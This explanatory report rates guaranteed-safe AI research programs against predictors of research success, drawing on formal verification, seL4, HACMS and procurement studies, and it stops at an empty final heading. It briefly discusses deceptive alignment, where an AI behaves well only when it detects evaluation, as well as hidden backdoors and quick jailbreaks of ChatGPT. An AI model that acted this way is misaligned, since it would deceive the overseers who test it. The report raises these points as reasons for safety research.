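# Guaranteed-safe AI research programs rated against predictors of program success

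## What guaranteed-safe AI proposes

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is a proof that the system will stay within stated limits, or a bound on the probability that it will, given an explicit mathematical model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, AI researchers who each had their own safety agenda. They and David Dalrymple found that these agendas had much in common at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023.

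The shared design has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes, by proof or by a probability bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Engineers used all three on simpler machines long before anyone applied them to modern AI, and the standard teaching example is a water tank.

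### A tank that must not overflow

*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) describes a water tank whose controller can change the flow only once per time interval. The water level is x, the maximum level is M and the length of the interval is ε. In the world model, the level changes at a rate equal to the flow f, at most ε passes before the controller acts again, and the level never drops below zero. The specification is that a tank whose level starts between 0 and M stays in that range in every possible run. The controller's one rule is that f may take any value up to (M − x)/ε.

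To prove that the tank never overflows, suppose the level x is at most M when an interval begins. After some time c, no longer than ε, the level is x + f·c. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen. If f is positive, f·c is at most f·ε, which the rule caps at M − x, so the level is still at most M. The level is therefore also within the limit when the next interval begins, and since the tank began within the limit, it never overflows. For example, with a maximum of 200 centimetres, a level of 170 and an interval of ten seconds, the cap on f is 3 centimetres a second. Ten seconds at that rate bring the water to exactly 200 centimetres, where the cap falls to zero.

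Logicians call a property such as "the level is at most M" an inductive invariant. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) treats a similar tank in the same way, showing that the property holds in the initial states and that every change preserves it. The lower limit needs no such argument because the modellers wrote it into the world model. This is harmless here, since a tank cannot hold a negative amount of water, but it means that part of the specification is true by assumption.

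Formal verification means proving by mathematical deduction that a system satisfies a stated property. For anything much bigger than this tank, people use a proof assistant, software in which they write proofs and which checks every step. *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains such a proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, for a controller that switches a pump on and off to keep the level between two bounds. The software automated most of the work, though the user still had to supply an invariant. The result is a proof certificate, meaning evidence for a claim in a form that a small, trusted program can check. Much of the hope behind guaranteed-safe AI rests on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding one may take enormous effort or an untrustworthy AI system, but Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

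The certificate proves a property of the equations, which may not hold for the physical system they describe. In *water level controller*, a university exercise by Bredereke (2003), a tank fills by one unit of height per unit of time, and a valve begins to close when the level reaches 10. Closing takes two units of time, so the water peaks at 12. Somebody who modelled the valve as closing instantly could give a valid proof that the level never passes 10, yet a tank 11 units high would flood.

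A safety proof takes as given the specification, the model of the hardware and its surroundings, and the proof checker itself. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that such a proof applies to the physical machine only as far as the model is adequate. It proposes a monitor, itself proved correct, that compares the machine's actual behaviour with the model while the machine runs. The monitor can detect that the guarantee no longer holds, but a fallback controller then has to make the machine safe.

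Formal verification is still useful on real equipment. *HyPLC* (2019) translated the control code of a water-treatment testbed into a formal model and found it unsafe because the first tank could overflow with only one valve open. It then tightened the conditions under which the controller acts, proved the new version safe and compiled it back into control code.

### Why the authors find testing insufficient

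AI companies mostly judge safety by observing how a system behaves, using standard tests and "red teams" who try to provoke bad behaviour before release. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this finds real faults, but argue that when testing finds none, it does not show how many remain. They cite ChatGPT. Its evaluation took several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A malicious developer could even plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

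Tests can also provide estimates of failure rates. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, the authors accept that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would complete such a run without a failure more than a third of the time. The estimate also applies only while road conditions stay the same, so it would no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

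The authors expect this kind of mismatch to be normal for advanced AI, for two reasons. A system might recognise that it is being evaluated and behave well only then, which is known as deceptive alignment. A powerful system also changes the world it operates in, so the situations it meets later will differ from the ones its testers thought of. Nora Ammann, a co-author, gave the same two reasons in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

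The paper supports its case for proof with a comparison to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports theory in general more than it supports proof, and the loads on a bridge are far easier to list than the effects of a general AI system. The argument that changing conditions undermine testing is stronger, but they also undermine proofs, because a world model can go out of date. A proof still has the advantage that its assumptions must be written down, so a regulator can dispute them and a monitor can check whether they still hold. The paper also calls for testing to continue alongside proof.

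### The definition

In the 2024 paper a guaranteed-safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce. There may be several world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them. The system must meet three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
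2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a probability bound, an asymptotic guarantee (one that becomes exact only as computation grows without limit) or something comparable.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of overestimating them.

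The third criterion is the demanding one. For the tank, the relevant effects come down to a single number.

An appendix gives the same definition in symbols. A policy π, which stands for the AI system, maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier V computes or estimates. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) falls in a range fixed as permissible.

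The world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than a single one because of Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be assigned a probability. For example, nobody can write down reliable odds for what a particular person will do next. The modellers can instead list the behaviours they consider possible and require the guarantee to hold for every one of them. This avoids made-up odds, but a longer list leaves fewer useful actions that meet the requirement.

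If modellers can bound the error in their world model, they can calculate how the guarantee weakens with each step. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step. A system proven safe over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps and about 37 per cent over a million. The authors suggest clearing a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

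The definition doesn't specify how developers build the AI system, which can be an uninterpretable neural network. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann described the three components as a gate. The AI system proposes an action or plan, which goes ahead only if the verifier finds that its chance of violating the specification is below a set threshold. The world model in the gate is separate from any world model the AI system has learned.

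Some guarantees don't need a world model. "The controller never sets a flow above (M − x)/ε, where x is the sensor reading" only relates inputs to outputs, so one can prove it from the control program alone, and it holds even if the sensor is broken or the tank has an unmentioned second inlet. Proving that "the tank never overflows" also requires some description of how water behaves, because overflowing is an outcome outside the program. Most of what people want from AI safety is guarantees about outcomes. For example, whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmful depends on drugs, bodies and what the patient does next, none of which appears in the text of the reply.

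### Three scales of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. The levels are, in brief:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad-hoc tests |
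| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known science | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | Logic at the top, with neural networks supplying some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's outputs |
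| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and humans audit | The same attacks, with a view of internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A procedure that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As 7, with a known measure of what a finite run has left uncovered |
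| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | As 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" holds that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. The step from 7 to 8 is the important one, because at level 7 the search eventually converges, but an engineer who stops it after a year cannot tell how much it has missed. The paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI also admits asymptotic guarantees, so a system could qualify without providing the strong guarantees the paper calls for. Level 10 is unnecessary where a formal proof exists, since a small program can check the proof in place of a human reader.

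The tank has a level 3 specification and a proof that anyone can read. Its world model is harder to rate. The paper puts hand-built models at level 4 or 5, but the tank's equation comes with no derivation from physics, so level 3 seems a better fit.

High levels on one scale do not make up for low levels on another. For example, a flawless proof about a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator. However, designers may mix levels within one system, using rigorous models of its sensors and cruder models of the people around it.

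Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, for instance to keep a drone inside a safe region. Concepts like "harm" are harder to specify. The paper's appendix sketches a definition in which an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The authors concede that building this into a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". A simpler proxy for harm may track it well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy.

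World models become difficult to build at a similar point. People can build them by hand for an aircraft controller, whose environment is known. For the economy or an ecosystem, the authors expect that machines will have to learn them, and many learning methods produce confident but wrong predictions in new situations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research directions, but describes sound abstractions of physical laws and similar models as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents learned models that are open to formal analysis as a vision for the next generation of AI agents. It cites encouraging partial results, such as learned models with a measurable error, but no finished system.

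### The family, and two goals of different size

The 2024 paper names seven agendas as central examples:

- Christian Szegedy's autoformalization program would have machines translate informal mathematics into a formal language and learn to prove the results.
- Jeannette Wing's trustworthy AI extends formal verification from ordinary software to AI.
- Verified AI, from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, sets out principles for proofs about systems with learned components.
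- Stuart Russell's provably beneficial AI has the machine serve human preferences about which it remains uncertain.
- Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want provably compliant systems from the hardware upward.
- Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, aims to use AI to help build the world models and proofs.
- Yoshua Bengio's cautious scientist AI would weigh many theories of the world at once and bound the risk of an action across them.

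These agendas share an architecture but differ greatly in how much of the world they have to model. The narrow goal is a guarantee for one bounded component or domain, and the full goal is a guarantee for a highly capable, general AI system acting in the open world. The paper's examples range between the two. The examples near the narrow goal include a login system that nobody can enter without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. An example near the full goal is an AI "climate agent" that devises geoengineering schemes and verifies that they will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems.

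Dalrymple and colleagues say the modest items may be feasible even if the most ambitious ones are not, and would still be worth having. On The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Ben Goldhaber likewise talked about showing how safe a system is in a narrow area, such as power infrastructure.

A narrow goal can still be hard. Self-driving is a single domain, yet Goldhaber noted that even a rule against crossing a double yellow line needs exceptions, such as to avoid a person in the road. But success at a narrow goal is weak evidence that the full goal is achievable. A better proof assistant helps with both, but a model of a tank, or even of a motorway, contributes very little to a model of everything a general AI system might affect.

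## Six predictors of research program success

A predictor is a feature of a research program that is visible before the outcome and associated with success. Six seem most relevant to guaranteed-safe AI: whether the problem is well posed, how mature the formal methods are, how quickly the team finds out that it is wrong, whether the program has testable milestones, whether its funding will last, and who leads it. Researchers have measured something close to the first two, though in studies of chemical plants and weapons. Evidence for the other four is weaker, and for funding and leadership it is largely expert opinion.

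### A clear goal and mature methods

A problem is well posed if its written statement specifies what would count as solving it. "The water level never exceeds M" meets that standard, but "The AI system causes no harm" doesn't until somebody defines harm. A team with a vague goal cannot estimate how much work remains and may spend years on a result that turns out not to be what its sponsors wanted.

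The best evidence comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) draws on confidential data from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of which used some process for the first time. It compares 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with their final costs. The earliest estimates averaged 49 per cent of the final cost, and the latest 93 per cent. These figures exclude the effects of unforeseen inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which together explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

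Merrow and his co-authors scored how well defined each project was at the time of each estimate, from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (not defined at all). The score combined how far the engineering had progressed with how well the team knew the site. Their regression also controlled for the share of new technology, the number of process steps and a few other factors. Each extra level of vagueness lowered the ratio of estimated to final cost by about 4 percentage points, or by more than 6 if the process was still in research and development. Vagueness therefore reduces an estimate's accuracy more when the technology is also new, as it usually is in guaranteed-safe AI.

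Project definition is a weaker requirement than well-posedness, however. A chemical firm knows what its plant should produce, and only five of the 40 plants changed their planned product or capacity. The firms lacked detail about the design and the site, whereas a program that cannot define "harm" lacks a defined goal. The pattern extends beyond chemistry. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, found that poor definition, changes of scope and technical novelty were main sources of error in cost estimates for every type of system they examined.

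The second predictor, maturity of formal methods, is how close existing proof techniques come to what the program needs. A team can plan how to apply suitable tools that already exist, but it can't schedule the invention of new ones. The available studies measure the maturity of technology in general, not of formal methods specifically.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, assesses major weapon programs every year. Its 2006 report, *Defense Acquisitions*, covers 52 programs worth more than $850 billion. GAO counted a technology as mature once it had been shown to work in the environment where it would be used. Research and development costs grew by an average of 4.8 per cent over the first full estimate in programs whose critical technologies were all mature at the start, and by 34.9 per cent in the others. The Department of Defense preferred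 a looser standard, which required only a demonstration in a "relevant" environment. Costs grew by 18.8 per cent in programs that met this standard, so testing in merely similar conditions seems to have left much of the risk.

The gap looks large, but only a tenth of the programs met GAO's strict standard, so the 4.8 per cent figure rests on about five programs. Those programs may also have been attempting something easier. The 2007 edition of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* gives similar figures, 2.6 and 32.3 per cent, but it probably covers many of the same programs, so it adds little independent support. Not every later analysis of GAO's data reproduces the pattern, and some programs overran badly after their managers had declared the technology mature.

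More recent experience suggests that a tight schedule does not solve the problem. The Pentagon has a fast track for programs meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. In several annual assessments, GAO found that almost half of these programs had started with immature technologies, and it reported in 2025 that this had led to lengthy development. According to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), GAO judged seven of eight current fast-track projects technologically immature. In 2026, GAO was still asking the department to address this in its rules for rapid programs.

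In the RAND data, plants that used immature technology also performed worse once built. Merrow and colleagues had output figures for 43 plants in the second six months after start-up. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 per cent of design capacity, and the rest averaged 66 per cent. In the regression, each new step lowered performance by nearly 10 percentage points, while adding proven steps made no difference. Merrow and colleagues attribute this to the way the steps are linked, since the failure of one major unit may stop the whole plant. A safety guarantee has a similar structure, because an error in the world model, the specification or the verifier is enough to invalidate it. A program that has to invent all three therefore faces more risk than one that has to invent only one, even if that one is hard.

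One of the RAND measures comes close to a test of world models. Engineers size the equipment in a plant with equations that describe every flow of heat and material through it, which they either take from data on earlier plants or calculate from theory. The share of equations taken from data had a correlation of 0.76 with the plant's performance, the highest of any measure of novelty in the study. With other factors held constant, a plant whose equations all came from data would run 33 points closer to its design capacity than one whose equations all came from theory. Chemistry has good theory by most standards, but a world model of an economy or an ecosystem would have to start from much weaker theory, often with no earlier comparable system to measure.

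### Feedback and milestones

Feedback speed is how quickly researchers learn whether something they tried worked. Someone writing a proof in a proof assistant may learn within seconds that a step is invalid, while someone modeling a policy's effects on the climate may wait decades to discover a mistake. A team with fast feedback can make more attempts and discards less work after each mistake.

That argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. GAO looked at 29 weapon programs that had finished development and found that their costs had risen by 28.3 per cent in total. Only 8.5 percentage points of the rise came before the critical design review, which usually takes place about halfway through development, and 19.7 came after it. GAO attributes this to programs going ahead without the knowledge they need and discovering problems late. But programs may also spend more in the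 second half of development, so some of the growth would appear there anyway. GAO had no comparison group of programs with faster feedback.

The chemical plants show how expensive it is to discover problems after a firm has paid to build a plant. On average, they reached about 63 per cent of capacity in the seventh to ninth months after start-up and improved only marginally in the next three. Merrow and colleagues note that a plant that still runs badly after a year has serious problems and needs substantial new investment.

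A program also needs fast feedback on every essential component. It can have rapid feedback on its proofs and almost none on its world model, and the essential component with the slowest feedback determines how soon the team can trust the whole system.

A milestone is testable if someone outside the team can tell whether the team has reached it. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, describe a good example from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research. In 2010 ARPA-E asked for electric-vehicle batteries that would store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the typical cost was $800 to $1,200. The $35 million program funded ten teams. ARPA-E set both targets before the work began, and anyone with a battery and suitable equipment could check the storage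 target.

George Heilmeier, who directed the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, expected every proposal to answer the same list of questions. These include what the proposers are trying to do, stated without jargon, and what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success. Many funders still use the list, but it is an experienced research manager's advice and comes without evidence that programs with good answers do better.

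Goldstein and Kearney (2020) come closer to such evidence in *Know when to fold 'em*. Using ARPA-E's internal data, they found that its staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects of similar final size. This suggests that the staff could recognise a struggling project while it was still running. It isn't evidence that milestones make a project succeed, because the staff were cutting projects that already looked weak. Recognising weak projects mainly benefits a funder with many projects, which can move money from the failing ones to the others.

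### Money and leadership

A program fails if it runs out of money before it reaches its goal, but the evidence that having more than enough money helps is weak. Among the RAND plants, total capital cost had a correlation of only 0.07 with performance, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Large budgets did not prevent cost growth in weapon programs either. GAO found that projected development costs had risen by about 40 per cent in the five most expensive programs of 2006, compared with 37 per cent across a set of 26 programs. But both results concern the size of a project and are weak evidence about whether its funding was adequate. The ARPA-E projects with reduced budgets did produce less, but their poor performance may have caused the cuts. The case for funding as a predictor therefore rests on judgement, and the sensible measure is how long the money will last.

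Leadership matters because when feedback shows that the plan is wrong, somebody needs the expertise to understand it and the authority to change the plan. ARPA-E's program directors have both. They are technical experts on renewable three-year terms who design their programs and recommend which projects to fund. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that the law also requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

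The National Academies considered this arrangement important to the agency's work but wrote that the absence of such features "would not guarantee failure, and their presence does not ensure success". This is an expert committee's judgment, with no effect size. In *How Management Practices Can Affect Project Outcomes*, Myers and Devey (1984) went back to the RAND data to try to relate management practices to cost, schedule and performance, but they had limited data on management and described their analysis as exploratory.

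Goldstein and Kearney's study of proposals to ARPA-E between 2009 and 2015 comes closest to a measurement. Outside reviewers scored each proposal on likely impact, technical merit, team qualifications and management plan. Program directors could ignore the scores, and about half of the projects the agency funded had low ones. On average, these projects did as well as the others on short-term measures such as patents and publications. Directors were more likely to choose a proposal if the reviewers disagreed about it, particularly if at least one strongly supported it.

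The directors' freedom did no visible short-term harm. It is unknown whether it led to better research, since the study has no results for the proposals that ARPA-E turned down, and breakthroughs may take longer to appear than patents. The evidence on ARPA-E also comes from a small group of people. Goldstein and Kearney began this analysis as consultants for the National Academies' assessment, and Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies. Both also co-wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019), on the promises and challenges of the "ARPA model".

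### How far the evidence carries

Most of these studies come from engineering and procurement, and they measure success by costs, delays and output. Research programs can also fail by never producing what they set out to produce. The RAND sample contains only plants that firms built, so it leaves out designs that engineers gave up on earlier. Factors that double the cost of a plant may well also make a research goal unreachable, but none of the studies tests that.

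Hindsight may also bias the RAND regressions, because they include firms' ratings of how difficult development had been, made after the plants had been built and started up. An engineer who knows that a plant ran badly may remember its development as harder than it seemed. The regressions explain 83 per cent of the variation in cost accuracy and 90 per cent of the variation in performance, but Merrow and his co-authors chose the variables from a longer list and checked them against the same plants, so the equations would probably do worse on new plants. The researchers advise "extreme care" and suggest that each firm fit an equation to its own projects.

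The predictors are also not independent. The items in RAND's measure of project definition had an average correlation of nearly 0.7, and no estimate in the sample reached full definition while the process was still in research and development. Something similar should hold for guaranteed-safe AI. If nobody can define "harm", the team can't write a milestone that tests for it and will get little useful feedback about it. A program with low ratings on definition, milestones and feedback may therefore have one underlying problem, and counting each rating separately would overstate its weaknesses.

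Research on peer review gives another reason to be modest about these ratings. Goldstein and Kearney summarise three analyses of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which specialists scored after reading complete proposals. The first found that reviewers' scores explained some of the variation in later publications and citations. A reanalysis of the same data found that this held only for the very best scores, and a study of one of the institutes found no association. Ratings on six predictors can help rank programs roughly and identify a program's weakest point, but they don't justify a statement such as "this program has a 30 per cent chance of success".

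### The criteria

Each rating is low, medium or high. The criteria below are judgements informed by the studies. The studies supply only the threshold for high maturity, which is GAO's requirement that somebody has shown the technology working in real use.

| Predictor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | A key term, such as "harm", has no agreed formal meaning | Every key term has a formal meaning, but the statement leaves open a choice that affects the result, such as which conditions to cover | An outsider could check success from the written statement |
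| Maturity of formal methods | Nobody has proved this kind of property for any realistic system | Proofs exist for smaller or simplified systems | Proofs exist for systems of similar kind and size, and at least one such system is in real use |
| Feedback speed | Years, or only after deployment | Months, up to a year | Days or weeks |
| Testable milestones | No published milestones short of the final goal | Published milestones that lack either a date or a test an outsider could apply | At least two published milestones with dates and such tests, the first due within two years |
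| Funding | Less than two years of full-time work by a team | At least two years, but not enough to reach the goal, or no published estimate of the cost | Committed money covers the planned work up to the goal |
| Leadership | No named person is responsible for the whole, or the leader has neither a relevant record nor the authority to redirect work | A named leader has one of the two | A named leader has delivered a comparable project and can redirect or end parts of the work |

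Well-posedness measures whether an outsider could recognise success, not how likely success is, so a precise but impossible goal would still rate high. The low rating for maturity means that the program depends on something that hasn't been invented yet, not that a proof is impossible. Feedback speed is rated by the slowest essential component. If a team can check its proofs in a day but needs five years to find out whether its world model is right, the rating is low.

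The funding criterion deliberately measures a program's funding against the cost of the full goal. Nobody knows what it would cost to guarantee the safety of a general AI system in the open world, so even a very well-funded program can be rated no higher than medium until it publishes a credible estimate.

### How the ratings work

Three efforts whose results are already known serve as precedents: the verified software of seL4 and HACMS, a formal safety rule for self-driving cars, and proofs about neural networks. Their ratings are based only on what an informed observer could have known at the start, and are then compared with the outcomes. Fixed criteria reduce hindsight bias but don't remove it. Three cases are far too few for a statistical test, but they can show whether problems later appeared where ratings were low.

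The four live proposals are autoformalization, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, LawZero's Scientist AI, and the provably compliant systems of Tegmark and Omohundro. Each has two sets of ratings, one for its narrow goal and one for its full goal. Programs revise their plans, as ARIA has done with Safeguarded AI, so the ratings apply to the plans as of October 2026. When a proposal is a field with several competing groups, the funding and leadership ratings are for the best-placed group. Each rating includes the reason for it and the development that would change it.

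The water tank shows why two sets are necessary. A program to verify the tank's controller would rate high on well-posedness, maturity and feedback speed. Suppose the same team, with the same money, now promises an AI system that will run a city's water supply "without harm". The phrase "without harm" lowers well-posedness to low. Maturity drops because nobody has proved such a property for a realistic system, and feedback speed drops because some harms to health take years to appear. The leader may be just as capable, but money that was ample for the tank would no longer cover the work.

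The six ratings are not combined into a total score, because no study provides the weights and because a total would let generous funding compensate for a goal that nobody can state. The RAND finding about linked process steps suggests looking first at the lowest rating and at whether the program has a credible way to raise it. If the evidence for a rating falls between two levels, the lower one is given.

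## seL4 and HACMS: verified software that withstood attack

The first precedent is a pair of linked projects, seL4 and HACMS. seL4 is an operating-system kernel that researchers at NICTA, a laboratory funded by the Australian government, proved correct in 2009. HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a DARPA program that used seL4 and similar tools to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. ARIA later used HACMS as a model for Safeguarded AI. Both projects largely achieved their goals. Other verified software has failed in ways its proofs did not cover, and two studies show where those faults were.

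### Proving a kernel correct

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps this part small by leaving tasks like controlling devices to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of processor-specific assembly code. They set out to prove functional correctness, meaning that the C code always behaves as a written specification requires.

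The team described the kernel in three layers and connected them by proofs in Isabelle. The abstract specification defines what each operation does, including the binary format of its inputs, but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds optimisations for speed. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any task that is ready or leave the processor idle. The executable specification makes the scheduler search through queues in order of priority, and the C code manipulates those queues in memory.

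A lower layer refines a higher one if it never does anything the higher layer forbids. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that pairs states of the lower layer with states of the higher one. Suppose R pairs a lower state s with a higher state σ. For every step the lower layer can take from s to some s′, the team had to show that the higher layer allows a step from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If the two layers start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps, by the same induction that shows the water tank never overflows. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

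The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 per cent of the effort in the proof that connects the two specifications. One is that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type. Every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant, so a new feature can break one in a distant part of the code.

The proof also needs a world model, here the processor and the programs it runs. The team assumed nothing about the programs. In the model, programs may change any memory they can access, in any way, so the guarantee covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Dalrymple and colleagues want to handle Knightian uncertainty about people in the same way. This approach takes little work for a kernel because programs can only reach the kernel through a few fixed entry points.

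If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and cannot be subverted by malformed input. In 2009 the team assumed that the C compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. They also assumed that the kernel correctly handled caches and the translation lookaside buffer, which stores recently used memory addresses, and they checked this handling only by ordinary testing. The researchers later extended the proofs to access control, information flow and machine code (Klein, Andronick et al., *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). On processors that the machine-code proof supports, the compiler no longer has to be correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the assembly code, start-up code, caches and address translation as places where faults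 may remain, and the developers review these parts by hand.

The specification could also describe the wrong behaviour. Klein and colleagues concede this, but point out that the specification is easier to analyse than the C code because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long when both are written in the same notation.

Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and porting the kernel to another processor. Most of the 144 were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. A dedicated testing campaign would probably have caught some of them, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof.

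### What the proofs cost

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, or roughly 680 per person-year, not counting the work on tools. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to need only six person-years of proof. They also compared their costs with those of high-level security certification, which at the industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line would cost $87 million for seL4 and provide less assurance.

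Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, collected figures for several verified systems. Four of them allow a comparison of code with proof:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, with later proofs | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13, excluding tools |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
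| A cryptographic routine (SHA-256/HMAC) | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
| RockSalt, a checker for untrusted browser code | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |

The ratios vary by a factor of ten, so there is no standard amount of effort for verifying a line of code. Fisher and colleagues also warn that all the systems they list apart from seL4 and the compiler CompCert are research prototypes, whose figures may understate the effort required. People wrote these proofs largely by hand, and AI systems that write proofs could change the figures considerably.

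Changes to seL4 require further proof work. A new system call that only combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Adding a new kind of access permission, which the kernel creates and deletes on the fly, changed less than 5 per cent of the code but broke many invariants. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17 per cent of the original effort.

### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

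HACMS tested whether formal methods could make whole vehicles much harder to hack. DARPA funded it largely because seL4 and CompCert already existed. The "Air Team" worked first on an open-source quadcopter, then applied the same techniques to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the program at DARPA, describe three 18-month phases but give no budget.

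A "red team" of professional penetration testers first attacked the unmodified vehicles. They had six weeks with the documentation and source code and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

In the first phase, the Air Team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language, Ivory, that rules out many common memory errors. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. At seL4's rate, proving full functional correctness for that much code would have taken more than a hundred person-years, so the team proved weaker properties. It proved that the software is memory safe, which blocks attacks such as buffer overflows, and that the quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. It also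 proved that every valid message the quadcopter receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The red team returned after 16 months, again with full access to the design and the code, and failed to break in within six weeks.

The second phase was a harder test. Few manufacturers can replace all of a vehicle's software, so the Air Team added an unverified camera application running on Linux. seL4 kept both in a partition separate from the security-critical code. The red team received administrator rights inside the Linux partition and could run any program there. In six weeks, it could neither get out of the partition nor disrupt the flight of either vehicle. In one attack, it destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but the flight controls were unaffected. The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no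 difference in handling.

In the third phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area. Malicious software could not make the helicopter leave this area, whether a maintenance worker loaded the software or it came preinstalled on a camera.

A better team or a longer attempt might still have succeeded. The first phase is also weak evidence that the proofs themselves made the vehicle more secure. The original quadcopter had no security, so requiring credentials would have stopped some attacks, and nobody attacked a vehicle that had been redesigned with equal care but without proofs. The second phase is stronger evidence because the attackers started inside the computer and had to defeat exactly the separation that the seL4 team had proved.

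DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded hardware attacks on the quadcopter. The proofs also covered only hijacking, not flight safety. A helicopter with memory-safe software can still fly into a hill, and proving that it won't would require a world model that includes terrain and weather.

### Where verified software failed

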